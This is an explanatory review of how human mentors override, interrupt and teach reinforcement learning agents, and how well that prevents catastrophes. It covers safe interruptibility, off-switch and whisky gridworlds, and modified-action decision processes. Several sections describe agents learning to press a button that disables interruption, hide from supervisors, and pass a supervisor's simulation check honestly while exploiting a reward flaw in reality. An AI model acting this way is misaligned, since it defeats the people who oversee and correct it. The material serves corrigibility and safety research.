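# How a human mentor can intervene while a reinforcement learning agent learns, and how well it prevents catastrophes

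## Learning by trial when some errors cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave by acting and receiving a number, the reward, that scores the result. Nobody gives the agent the right answers beforehand, but over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. Losing a life in a video game does no harm, but on a road or in an operating theatre, some of the actions an agent might try would injure people, and later success would not undo those injuries.

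One remedy is to have a human supervise the agent while it learns. The human can stop an action, take control, or answer when the agent asks what to do. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this supervisor a mentor in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. A program already known to be safe can also serve as the mentor. A mentor may improve how the agent behaves after training, and may also reduce the harm done during training. These effects need to be considered separately, because an agent can drive faultlessly after training even if it crashed forty times while learning.

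### States, actions and rewards

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (in the video game Pong, the positions of the ball and the paddles), picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state. It picks actions according to its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. This process is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, write it as a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, T gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state, R is the reward function, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

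The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards discounted by a factor γ, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. Discounting also shrinks distant harm, so at this γ a penalty 300 steps ahead counts for about 5 per cent of its full size in the present decision.

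Many tasks are split into episodes, such as individual games. Each episode begins from a fresh starting state, which undoes any damage the agent did in the previous one.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, shows how experience turns into a policy. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step, having received reward r and arrived in state s′, it makes the update

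Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′ and α, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Most of the time the agent then takes the action with the highest Q. With a small probability ε it takes a random one instead. This second part is exploration, and without it the agent could settle on the first tolerable action and never find a better one.

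### Why the agent has to make the mistake first

In its simplest form, the update changes only the entry for the action the agent has just taken. If the agent has never driven off a ledge, no update has lowered its estimate of that action's value. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. Model-free agents, such as Q-learners, learn which actions lead to reward without learning to predict what the environment will do. A similar action can be enough because most modern agents estimate Q with a neural network, so one experience also changes the estimates for neighbouring states. The agent may therefore learn from driving off one ledge to avoid the next, but it still has to fall once. A larger penalty would not prevent that first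 fall, because the agent receives the penalty only afterwards.

Exploration causes a further problem because it continues after the agent has learned that an action is fatal. Suppose an agent has four actions, ranks the fatal one last, and picks among all four at random with probability ε = 0.1. It will still pick the fatal action on 2.5 per cent of its visits to that state, and the chance that it does so at least once in 100 visits is 92 per cent.

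A model-based agent learns to predict the next state and reward, and plans with the predictions, so it could in principle work out that an action is catastrophic without taking it. Saunders and colleagues compare this to chemists, who know to avoid exposure to certain substances even if no human has ever been exposed to them. But García and Fernández (2015) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the agent has to explore to build an accurate model, and that exploring aggressively can itself end in catastrophe. One answer they cite is to learn the model from a teacher's demonstrations, which again requires a mentor.

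Another line of work changes what the agent maximises, not how it explores. García and Fernández reproduce an example from Heger (1994) with two policies, whose expected returns are 311 + 2γ and 310 + 2γ. An ordinary agent chooses the first, but an agent that maximises the worst case chooses the second, because its worst outcome is 310 + 2γ, compared with 44 + 2γ for the first. This is a sensible way to choose a finished policy, but it does little to make training safer. García and Fernández note that most methods of this kind aim to produce a safe final policy and do not address safe exploration.

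### The Heaven or Hell problem

The problem affects learning algorithms in general. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate it with a single choice between two actions. One action leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and the agent has no way to know which is which.

No learner can guarantee a good result here. Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step, Hell gives 0, and the agent can leave neither. Two worlds can differ only in which of two actions leads to Heaven and which to Hell. Before its first choice the agent has seen the same things in both worlds, so it takes action 1 with the same probability p in both. It therefore lands in Hell with probability p in one world and 1 − p in the other, and at least one of these probabilities is one half or more. Over T steps in the worse world, the agent's expected reward is at least T/2 lower than that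 of a policy that goes straight to Heaven. This shortfall relative to a reference policy is called regret. A learner usually counts as successful if its regret per step shrinks towards zero over time, but in the worse world it never falls below one half. Adding a third action, "stay put for no reward", would not help, since an agent that stays put forever never reaches Heaven.

Guarantees therefore need an assumption from outside, and Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues sort the existing theory by which of three it makes.

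The most common assumption is that the agent can recover from every error. Resetting the environment after each episode ensures this, as does requiring that every state be reachable from every other. A subtler version is to judge the agent only against the best it could still achieve from its current state. An agent trapped where all actions are equally bad then counts as performing perfectly.

In a smaller body of work, the designer gives the agent prior knowledge, such as exactly which actions violate a safety constraint, or one policy known to be safe from which it can explore. In practice, an agent can also learn about dangerous actions in a simulator, or start from a policy that imitates human demonstrations. Saunders and colleagues doubt that either method is sufficient alone. They argue that simulating people accurately is infeasible for many tasks, and that these are the tasks where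 safety matters most. An imitator, they add, can still act unsafely if it drifts from the demonstrated behavior or continues to learn by trial.

The remaining option is outside help. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent can learn which road to take by asking one question of a mentor who knows both. In a world with many states, the agent must also know when to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) stress in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that being allowed to ask is not enough if the agent has no way to decide when to do so.

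### Which errors count, and when a mentor could stop them

The word "catastrophe" has two definitions in this literature. Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the human overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A car that is learning to drive may go too slowly, for example, but it may never hit a pedestrian. Plaut, Zhu and Russell define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including small-scale cases such as a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle.

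The definitions usually pick out the same events, but they can differ because the first depends on a person's judgement and the second on what the environment allows. Saunders and colleagues tested their method on Atari games by declaring certain outcomes catastrophic, though nothing in an Atari game is irreparable. It is more worrying when a mentor fails to recognise an irreparable error, because no intervention that relies on the mentor's judgement will stop it.

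A mentor has to understand more of the task when the decisive error comes long before the catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe locally avoidable if a change of action just before it would still avert it. In their version of Pong, the paddle must not enter a zone at the bottom of the screen. Moving up at the last moment prevents this, so the mentor only needs to see the danger coming and know one safe action. Losing a point, however, often can't be prevented just before the ball passes the paddle, because the agent made its critical error hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent that loss, the mentor has to recognise a losing position while it still looks ordinary, and may have to play well for some time to get out of it. Driving involves both kinds of catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues tested only locally avoidable catastrophes and expected their method to be more useful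 for these, which limits how far their results generalise.

### Who steps in, and what changes

García and Fernández's standard classification of outside help separates methods that change the optimisation criterion, like Heger's, from methods that change exploration. Exploration can follow a measure of risk or draw on external knowledge, which can be a starting point for learning, a fixed set of demonstrations, or advice from a teacher during learning. When the agent meets a state that the starting point or the demonstrations did not cover, a teacher can still give advice. García and Fernández divide advice by whether the agent or the teacher begins the exchange.

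In one group of methods, the learner asks a teacher for help. Clouse (1997) let an agent ask either at a fixed rate or when its highest and lowest Q-values for a state were close together, suggesting that it could not tell which action was better. This test is unreliable in mazes, where the true values are also close. In García and Fernández's own method, the agent asks when its current state is further than a threshold θ from every state in memory. They found that a sharp threshold may bring the teacher in too late, so they replaced it with a probability of following the teacher that rises as the agent approaches unfamiliar states.

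In the other group, the teacher gives advice without being asked. The advice may be a single action, typed if-then rules, or a reward. In a system by Vidal and colleagues (2013), the teacher presses a joystick button to punish a robot, drives it to a suitable position, and presses a second button to let it continue learning. The agent doesn't have to recognize when it needs help, but the teacher has to watch constantly and has no rule for when to give advice.

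Some methods share control between the agent and the teacher. Rosenstein and Barto's method, for instance, executes a weighted average of their actions, with weights that shift according to confidence. This can work well for motor commands, but it can also be dangerous, because averaging a swerve to the left with a swerve to the right can steer a vehicle straight ahead.

Later work adds an automatic detector as a third party that can begin an intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a learned program that decides when to take over from a robot's policy, what to do, and when to give control back, with human takeover as a backstop. The paper contrasts this with two robot-training methods, HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL, in which a human operator decides when to take over, and with ThriftyDAgger, in which novelty and estimated risk trigger a request for help. The table lists the possibilities.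 Most of its other examples come from Saunders and colleagues and from the methods that García and Fernández survey.

| What changes | The mentor starts it | The agent starts it | A detector starts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Override: the mentor replaces the action before it reaches the environment | Query: the agent asks which action the mentor would take | A Blocker, a classifier trained on the mentor's past interventions, replaces the action |
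| Control over many steps | Takeover: the operator seizes the controls and later returns them (HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL) | The agent requests a takeover in a novel or risky state (ThriftyDAgger) | A learned program takes over and returns control (*UniIntervene++*) |
| Reward | The mentor scores each step between −1 and 1 | The agent asks for a rating of what it did | The Blocker imposes a penalty for each action it stops |
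| Training data | The mentor scrolls back through a recorded run and marks actions good or bad | The agent asks for a demonstration when its confidence is low | A return below a set level triggers a demonstration |
| The run itself | The mentor stops the run and resumes it | The agent pauses for 1.5 seconds in each learning cycle so that the teacher can advise | A novelty detector holds an action until the mentor has judged it |

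*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) observes that stopping and resuming is the simplest kind of intervention. However, stopping the agent protects only where standing still is safe.

The rows differ in how soon they help. An override, a takeover or a pause can act before the harm happens. Changing the reward or the training data only affects later updates, so a mentor who can only send a score of −1 cannot stop a car that is about to crash. The columns differ in what they require. The mentor must be attentive and quick, an agent that asks for help must recognize that it is in trouble, and a detector must have a low miss rate, meaning that it lets through few of the catastrophic actions the agent attempts.

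One intervention often serves several roles. When the overseer in Saunders and colleagues' study blocks an action, the agent also receives a penalty, and the decision becomes a training example for the Blocker. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording such roles separately, because otherwise a single intervention can count as safety, training data and evidence of autonomy at once.

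### Measures

The first measure is the number of catastrophes during training, which equals the number of attempted catastrophes multiplied by the miss rate. Agents that behave very differently can have the same total. An agent that attempts 10,000 catastrophes under a mentor who misses one in a thousand causes ten. An agent that attempts ten without a mentor also causes ten, but it has learned to avoid danger, whereas the supervised agent would cause far more catastrophes if its mentor left.

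Final performance is the trained policy's return, or its regret relative to the mentor's policy. This measure should exclude what the mentor achieved. TORL-VLA, a robot-training method described in the physical-AI survey, uses a value estimate that doesn't credit the policy's earlier actions for a success reached after the mentor takes over.

The third measure is human time. When a person watches every step, Saunders and colleagues calculate it as the time per judgement multiplied by the number of observations judged. They estimate that a human needs at least about 0.1 seconds per observation, so a million observations would take about 28 hours at that speed. When the agent asks the mentor for help, the usual measure is the number of queries, and Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues require that queries become an ever smaller share of all steps. It is easy to improve any one of these measures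 at the expense of the others. For example, an agent can avoid collisions by never moving or by leaving every decision to a careful mentor.

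## Overriding an action, and what the agent learns from it

To override an action, a supervisor must be able to intercept it before it reaches the environment. The learning algorithm can then record the step with either the agent's original action or the replacement, and it can add a penalty or leave the reward unchanged. These choices determine whether the agent learns to avoid the danger, continues as if nobody had intervened, or finds a way around the supervisor.

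### Blending the supervisor's action with the agent's

Clouse and Utgoff gave a reinforcement learner a teacher in 1992, and Benbrahim and Franklin independently arrived at a similar design for a two-legged walking robot. In the robot, a pattern generator sent position commands to the joints, with small exploratory variations added. Pre-trained controllers called guardians changed any command that violated a safety or performance constraint. Rosenstein and Barto explain in *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture* (2002) that the supervisor in both designs taught the learner indirectly, because its action changed what happened next and the learner adjusted to the result.

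Rosenstein and Barto connected the supervisor to the learner directly. Their learner has two parts: an actor, which holds the policy, and a critic, which estimates the return V(s) to expect from each state. After each step the critic computes an error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is positive when the step went better than expected. If x is the actor's action, e a small exploratory variation and u the supervisor's action, the weighted average that reaches the environment is

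a = k(x + e) + (1 − k)u,

where k, between 0 and 1, is the actor's degree of autonomy and can differ from state to state. A full override is the case k = 0. Anything above that leaves some of the actor's choice in the mixture: if the actor wants to steer 40 degrees to the right, the supervisor wants 10, and k is 0.2, the ship turns 16 degrees. For policies that choose at random, k is the probability that the actor's action goes through whole.

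The actor's parameters w then change by the rule

w ← w + α [ kδe + (1 − k)(u − x) ] ∇x,

where ∇x is the gradient of the actor's action with respect to w. The first term moves the actor towards variations that turned out well, and the second moves it towards the supervisor's action. At k = 0 only the second term remains, so a full override is purely a lesson in imitation.

Benbrahim and Franklin's rule, in the same notation, multiplies the second term by δ as well, so the learner moves towards the supervisor's action only if the step went better than the critic predicted. Rosenstein and Barto object that the critic's estimates are poor early on, so the learner may move away from a supervisor who is right, and that it learns almost nothing from the supervisor once δ is small. The objection is especially strong for rescues, because a critic with no experience of crashes predicts that the trip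 will go well, and an emergency stop then counts as a worse result than predicted.

They tested their rule on a simulated ship crossing a current. The supervisor was a simple controller that always pointed the ship at the goal and took 1,111 seconds to reach it, about twice the optimal 536.6. With its help, the ship reached the goal on the first trial, which they describe as virtually impossible for reinforcement learning alone. The agent's autonomy in a region grew with the number of trials in which the ship had passed through it, and with their settings it reached 1 after about fifty such trials. It slowly declined in places the ship seldom visited. In an alternative scheme, the supervisor had full control for 1,000 trials and none afterward. This gave better performance after the handover but a lower total reward, because performance did not improve during those 1,000 trials.

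The schedule leaves a safety gap because autonomy rises with familiarity alone, so a dangerous stretch that the ship has crossed fifty times gets no more protection than open water. Rosenstein and Barto also let the actor lower k when it needs help, or the supervisor set k to 0 after losing confidence in the actor. In their second experiment, a person used a mouse to guide a simulated robot arm as it inserted a peg. After five to ten trials the actor could propose its own movements, but it had no information about which slot was the target, so the person stayed in charge and briefly corrected it when it headed for the wrong one. Rosenstein and Barto warn that such input can quickly undo what the actor has learned from reward.

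### A program between any agent and its environment

Rosenstein and Barto's rule needs access to the actor's parameters. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built an override that treats the agent as a black box. This protocol program, as they call it, receives a state and a reward and returns an action in the agent's place, but it can consult both the agent and a human first. The program can therefore change the states the agent observes, the rewards it receives, or the actions it sends out. The same design can keep an agent in a simulator until the human declares it ready.

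To block dangerous actions, the program passes the current state to the agent and checks the action the agent proposes. If the human's rule marks that action as unacceptable, the program sends nothing to the environment. It gives the agent a bad reward, shows it the same state again, and waits for another proposal. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a grid containing lava pits, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and entering the lava gives −200. When the agent tries to step into the lava, it stays where it is and receives a reward of −200 or lower. The agent isn't told that anyone intervened, so its data look the same as if the lava were a wall with a large penalty for walking into it.

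In a small, finite world, the program can store each blocked state-action pair in a table and block it automatically from then on. The human has to watch until the agent has attempted every catastrophic action once, and can then leave. The program guarantees that the agent never executes a forbidden pair, whichever pairs are on the list.

Usually nobody has such a list. Suppose instead that the human can roughly estimate the best return achievable after each action, and that no estimate is off by more than β. The program then blocks every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate for that state. It never blocks the best action, because that action's estimate is at most β too low and the highest estimate is at most β too high. Any action it allows has a true value at most 4β below the best, because the rule permits a gap of 2β between estimates, the allowed action's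 estimate may be β too high, and the best action's may be β too low. In the lava grid, the program would still block every step into a pit if the human's estimates were off by as much as 49 points.

Abel and colleagues also state the 4β bound for the value of the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers only one action at a time. An agent that loses 4β at every step can lose 4β/(1 − γ) in total, which is a hundred times as much when γ is 0.99. The single-action bound is the useful one for preventing catastrophes, though it requires the human's error to stay within β everywhere, including in situations the human never considered.

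Their main experiment used Catcher, a simplified relative of Pong. They added a large penalty for moving the paddle above a speed limit and compared an ordinary agent with one that the program blocked from speeding, over 16 runs each. After 400,000 actions, the ordinary agent had learned to avoid high speeds, and its average score was close to the protected agent's. But its total reward over all of training was about five times worse, so most of the benefit of blocking came during training.

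No person took part in that experiment, so it doesn't measure how reliably a human would block. The program read the paddle's speed directly from the game, which made its miss rate zero by construction. The result does show that blocking doesn't necessarily confuse the learner, even though the learner sees states that fail to change when they should. In a second experiment, a simulated taxi learned faster when the program blocked it from dropping off passengers anywhere but their destination.

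### Making an agent indifferent to interruption

Abel and colleagues' agent learns to stop trying blocked actions because a penalty follows each block. For some interventions, this would be the wrong lesson. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot earns nothing for that trip. This lowers the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, so a robot that treats the interruptions as part of its task will stay indoors. In other settings, an agent that expects reward from an action people keep interrupting may learn to prevent the interruption, for example by disabling the stop button.

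Orseau and Armstrong propose to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. An interruption scheme has three parts. A function I gives the probability, between 0 and 1, of calling for an interruption after the current history h. An interruption policy π′ sets what the agent does while interrupted, such as stepping away from a cliff. The number θ is the probability that the agent complies once somebody has pressed the button. If π is the agent's own policy, it takes action a with probability

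θI(h) π′(a | h) + (1 − θI(h)) π(a | h).

Under their definition, the underlying policy π is safely interruptible if, for every I and every π′, there is a schedule on which θ rises to 1 while π becomes optimal in the long run. Optimality is judged from the situations the interrupted agent actually reaches, by comparing π with the best policy for a world without interruptions. The strong version requires the gap in value between the two policies to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time. The agent should therefore learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's notice *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) presents the result as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building agents that do not resist correction.

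A policy that maximises reward with interruptions included can fail this test. In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample, the best uninterrupted behaviour is worth 2. Interruptions at least half the time reduce that to 1.75 or less, so the reward-maximising agent chooses an option worth 1.8 that keeps it away from the button. Further learning does not close the 0.2 gap between this option and the best uninterrupted behaviour.

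Q-learning passes. Its update looks at the best available next action, whichever action actually follows, so it doesn't matter who chose that one. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of the action that the agent really takes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

Sarsa updates the value of each action using a′, the next action taken. If an interruption imposes a′, any resulting loss of reward lowers the estimated value of the previous action, so Sarsa is not safely interruptible. A modified version, Safe Sarsa, is safely interruptible because it draws the a′ used in the update from the agent's own policy, even when the interruption policy is in control. Orseau and Armstrong prove that even an ideal, uncomputable agent can be safely interruptible in deterministic computable environments.

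The Q-learning theorem requires the agent to try every action, including catastrophic ones, in every state infinitely often, so the interruption cannot always work. One schedule that satisfies the proof sets both the exploration rate and the chance of ignoring the button to 1/√n on the nth visit to a state. On the hundredth visit, the button then fails one time in ten. If somebody presses the button on every visit to a state with four actions, the agent still takes each action at least 2.4 times on average in the first 10,000 visits, and this number grows without limit. Multiplying both rates by a constant below 1 slows the growth but does not stop it.

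If one of the four actions is fatal, a real agent will not survive long enough for the theorem to apply. The proof also assumes, as is common, that the agent can recover from every error, which excludes irreparable harm. Safe interruptibility therefore describes what an agent will have learned if it survives. Any protection during training comes from the override, which the theorem requires to be imperfect.

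### Two routes to the same goal

The warehouse example is easier to follow as a choice between two routes, with its rewards multiplied by ten. The short route gives a reward of 10 if the agent continues past the midpoint and 0 if it stops there, which ends the episode. Half the time, a supervisor overrides the agent at the midpoint, changing "continue" to "stop". The long route always gives a reward of 6. This version leaves out discounting and exploration. Over 100 trips on the short route, the agent chooses to continue 100 times and the supervisor intervenes 50 times.

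If Q-learning stores the action the environment received, its data contain 50 cases of "continue", all worth 10, and 50 cases of "stop", all worth 0. It therefore estimates the value of continuing as 10. One step earlier, the update uses the higher of the two midpoint values, so the estimated value of the short route is also 10. The agent takes the short route every time and earns 5 on average, less than it would have earned on the long route.

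Sarsa can reach a different answer from the same data. It also values "continue" at 10 and "stop" at 0, but it values the previous step by whichever action actually followed. That action was "stop" half the time, so the short route is worth 5 and the agent takes the long one.

Q-learning also gives 5 if the data contain the agent's intended action. All 100 entries are then labeled "continue", and half of them have a reward of 0. Taking the maximum over actions doesn't help, because the alternative has a value of 0.

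| Algorithm | Action stored at the midpoint | Value of the short route | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one executed | 10 | Short |
| Safe Sarsa | The one executed | 10 | Short |
| Sarsa | The one executed | 5 | Long |
| Q-learning | The one intended | 5 | Long |

The value of 10 depends on the supervisor allowing some trips. If the supervisor stops all of them, an algorithm that stores executed actions never records "continue", and the estimate stays at the value the programmer first set. An agent that starts with an estimate of 10 will keep attempting the short route forever.

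Suppose the supervisor stops those 50 trips because the agent would otherwise hit someone. An agent that values the short route at 10 attempts it 50 times in every 100 trips, so if the supervisor misses 2 per cent of the attempts, the agent hits one person per 100 trips. If the reward function includes a heavy penalty for a collision, the agent will eventually learn to avoid the short route, but it can learn this only from accidents the supervisor fails to prevent. An agent that values the short route at 5 learns to go the long way and then stops attempting the short one.

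The lower estimate keeps the agent away from the danger, but it can also give the agent a reason to disable the supervisor. If a button at the start does this for a penalty of 1, the agent can press it and then collect 10 on every trip, so pressing is worth 9. An agent that values the short route at 10 has no reason to press the button. An agent that values the short route at 5 would otherwise take the long route, which is worth 6, so it presses the button.

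The agent benefits from disabling the supervisor only because these rewards don't account for the people on the road. With a penalty of 100 for each collision, the value of pressing the button would be (10 − 100)/2 − 1 = −46. An agent that knew this would not press it, but a model-free agent would have to hit someone to learn it.

### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces two small test environments in which an agent should respond in opposite ways to changes in its actions. In one, the agent crosses a warehouse through a narrow corridor, where half the time an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. Episodes last at most 100 steps, so an interrupted episode scores −100. A short detour leads to a button that disables the interruption.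 The designers want the agent to ignore the button.

In the other environment, a bottle of whisky stands between the agent and a gold coin that gives a reward of 50. Drinking the whisky gives a reward of 5, but afterwards nine in ten of the agent's moves are exploratory, so it takes much longer to reach the coin. Here the agent should take into account how drinking will change its later actions, and walk around the bottle.

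The A2C algorithm learned to press the button. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, did not, but it drank the whisky. When Leike and colleagues gave Rainbow a Sarsa update, it avoided the whisky. They attributed the difference to whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. On-policy algorithms such as Sarsa and A2C learn the value of the behaviour they are following, including its flaws. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can learn the best policy while following a different one.

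Two details of their set-up suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Rainbow ignored the off switch only after they changed the code to store the executed action, "up", instead of the action the agent had proposed, "left". They also had to switch off a feature that adds up the real rewards from several steps before using the value estimate. With that feature on and set to three steps, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky, although it was nominally the same algorithm.

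### Modified-action decision processes

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) define a modified-action Markov decision process, which adds one element to the ordinary kind. The new element is a function P(a | π, s) that gives the probability that action a reaches the environment in state s when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary Markov decision process, this is the policy's own probability for a. It differs when the action is overridden, a motor is broken or the agent is drunk. Because P may depend on the entire policy and not only on the current choice, the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network, or tests the agent elsewhere, before letting it act.

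In an ordinary decision process, the usual objectives of reinforcement learning all lead to the same best policy. Langlois and Everitt prove that this no longer holds when something modifies the agent's actions.

Proposition 1 covers methods that search for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, which try variations of a whole policy and keep the successful ones. Overrides affect the total, so the best policy under this objective takes them fully into account.

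Proposition 2 covers Q-learning, which is designed to satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]. A solution to this equation is optimal for the same environment without overrides, because P does not appear in the equation. This extends Orseau and Armstrong's result to overrides of any kind, including those that depend on the whole policy.

Sarsa's equation can carry over to the new setting in two ways, which differ in where the next action a′ comes from. "Virtual Sarsa" draws a′ from the agent's own policy, and its solutions are the same as Q-learning's (Proposition 3). "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action that really took place, and its values are the true values of the agent's behaviour, overrides included (Proposition 4). These values account for later overrides, but the agent still picks the current action with the highest value as if that action were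 certain to go through. Empirical Sarsa's equations sometimes have no solution, for example when an override applies only to a policy that is completely certain of its choice.

Langlois and Everitt describe two adversarial incentives that can lead an agent to try to escape overrides. An agent with an adversarial state incentive steers towards states where overrides constrain it less, by hiding from the supervisor or disabling the off switch. An agent with an adversarial policy incentive adapts its policy to avoid triggering an override at the current step, for example by appearing harmless to a supervisor who inspects it. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa produce neither incentive, Empirical Sarsa produces only the state incentive, and direct reward maximization produces both.

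They tested this in an environment with a flawed reward function. The agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and one time in ten it ends up in the other place. Completing the task as intended gives a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw gives 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation and, if it would exploit the flaw there, makes the agent abort with a penalty of 3. For each algorithm, all 100 training runs ended with the same policy. The table shows these results and those from slightly modified versions of the off-switch and whisky environments.

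| Algorithm | Simulation test | Off switch | Whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, exploits in both places | Leaves it on | Drinks |
| Virtual Sarsa | Chooses reality, exploits in both places | Leaves it on | Drinks |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses the simulation, exploits in both places | Disables it | Avoids |
| Evolution strategies | Chooses reality, is honest in the simulation, exploits in reality | Disables it | Avoids |

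The stated rewards give an average result of −2.6 for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, 0.6 for Empirical Sarsa and 2.7 for evolution strategies. A consistently honest agent would earn 1.8. The best-scoring policy is therefore the one that deceives the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt compare it to a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well in a test to gain freedom where more is at stake. They consider the worst-scoring agents arguably the most desirable, because these agents keep getting caught by the supervisor's check, which makes the flaw in the reward function obvious.

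The results also show why Langlois and Everitt reject the explanation based on whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. Both versions of Sarsa are on-policy, so they would behave alike if that property determined their behavior. But Virtual Sarsa behaves like Q-learning in all three environments, although some of its runs in the off-switch environment wavered late in training, probably because the learning rate was fixed. The behavior depends on the objective the algorithm satisfies in the long run, which for Sarsa depends on where the next action in the update comes from. The older explanation still works as a rule of thumb because an ordinary on-policy program uses the next action it observed, which is the executed one.

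The theory does not cover policy-gradient methods, an important family of algorithms that includes A2C. These methods adjust the policy directly in the direction that seems to raise reward. Langlois and Everitt tested a simple one, REINFORCE, on a choice between three options with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, where the environment tended to execute whichever option the policy rated lowest. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa ignored the inversion and received −0.46 on average, while evolution strategies exploited it and received 0.55. REINFORCE did worst, at −0.54. Its behaviour matched none of the others, and Langlois and Everitt left it for later work. Their convergence proofs also assume a table of values and repeated visits to every state and action. An override can block those visits, so even an agent that explores at random may never meet the second assumption.

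### When several agents learn at once

An agent can also learn from overrides of another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake. Bob, in the car behind, never intervenes. Braking slows both cars down, which reduces their reward, but Adam doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is too close. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate. Adam can still take control of his car, but he can't slow down safely when there is snow on the road. This can happen even if each car runs an algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own.

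Orseau and Armstrong's definition relies on an optimal policy, but with several learners, each car's optimal policy depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the definition with two conditions. Agents must still explore enough despite the interruptions, and how each agent updates its values, given the current values, state and actions, must not depend on how often people interrupt. Q-learning meets the second condition if every agent observes all the others' actions, because a car can then tell a change in another car's action from a change in the road.

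Agents that see only their own actions fail to keep interruptions out of what they learn. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. Interruptions push the first player towards 0 and the second towards 1, which the second already prefers. When the first plays 0, it earns the reward only if the second explores, happens to pick 0 and is not interrupted. With an exploration rate of 10 per cent, this happens 5 per cent of the time without interruptions and 0.5 per cent of the time when interruptions succeed nine times in ten. The first player cannot tell why 0 now earns less, so its partner's interruptions affect the values it learns.

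El Mhamdi and colleagues propose telling every agent when any agent is interrupted, and discarding those steps from the training data. Discarding data can itself mislead an agent. For example, deleting every step that ended in a certain state would teach the agent that it could never reach that state. They prove that this does not happen in their model, because interruptions in it depend on the situation before the step, not on where the step leads.

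A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the work, thought the mechanism "overly strong" and asked for experiments. The mechanism can discard most of the training data. If people interrupt each of ten cars independently 10 per cent of the time, only 35 per cent of the steps are kept. The discarded steps are also the ones in which somebody saw a reason to step in, so agents trained this way learn least about the situations their supervisors found most worrying.

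### Which overrides an agent should learn from

No fixed rule handles both the off switch and the whisky correctly, but Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can get both right by choosing which action the algorithm stores for each kind of intervention. If it stores the executed action, Q-learning ignores the intervention. If it stores the intended action, Q-learning takes the intervention into account as part of how the environment responds, and would avoid the whisky. This works only if the intervention depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it does not cover a supervisor who judges the agent by its behaviour somewhere else, as in the simulation test.

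This suggests that a mentor should sort overrides by their reason. When the reason has nothing to do with the quality of the agent's choice, such as rain, maintenance or a colleague in the corridor, the data should record the executed action. When an override prevents a collision, the agent needs to learn from it, so the data should record the intended action, preferably with a penalty, as in Abel and colleagues' protocol. If a safety override is mistaken for a routine one, the agent will repeat the attempt for as long as it trains, and the mentor can never leave. Mistaking a routine override for a safety one will make the agent give up useful work or try to prevent the mentor from interrupting it.

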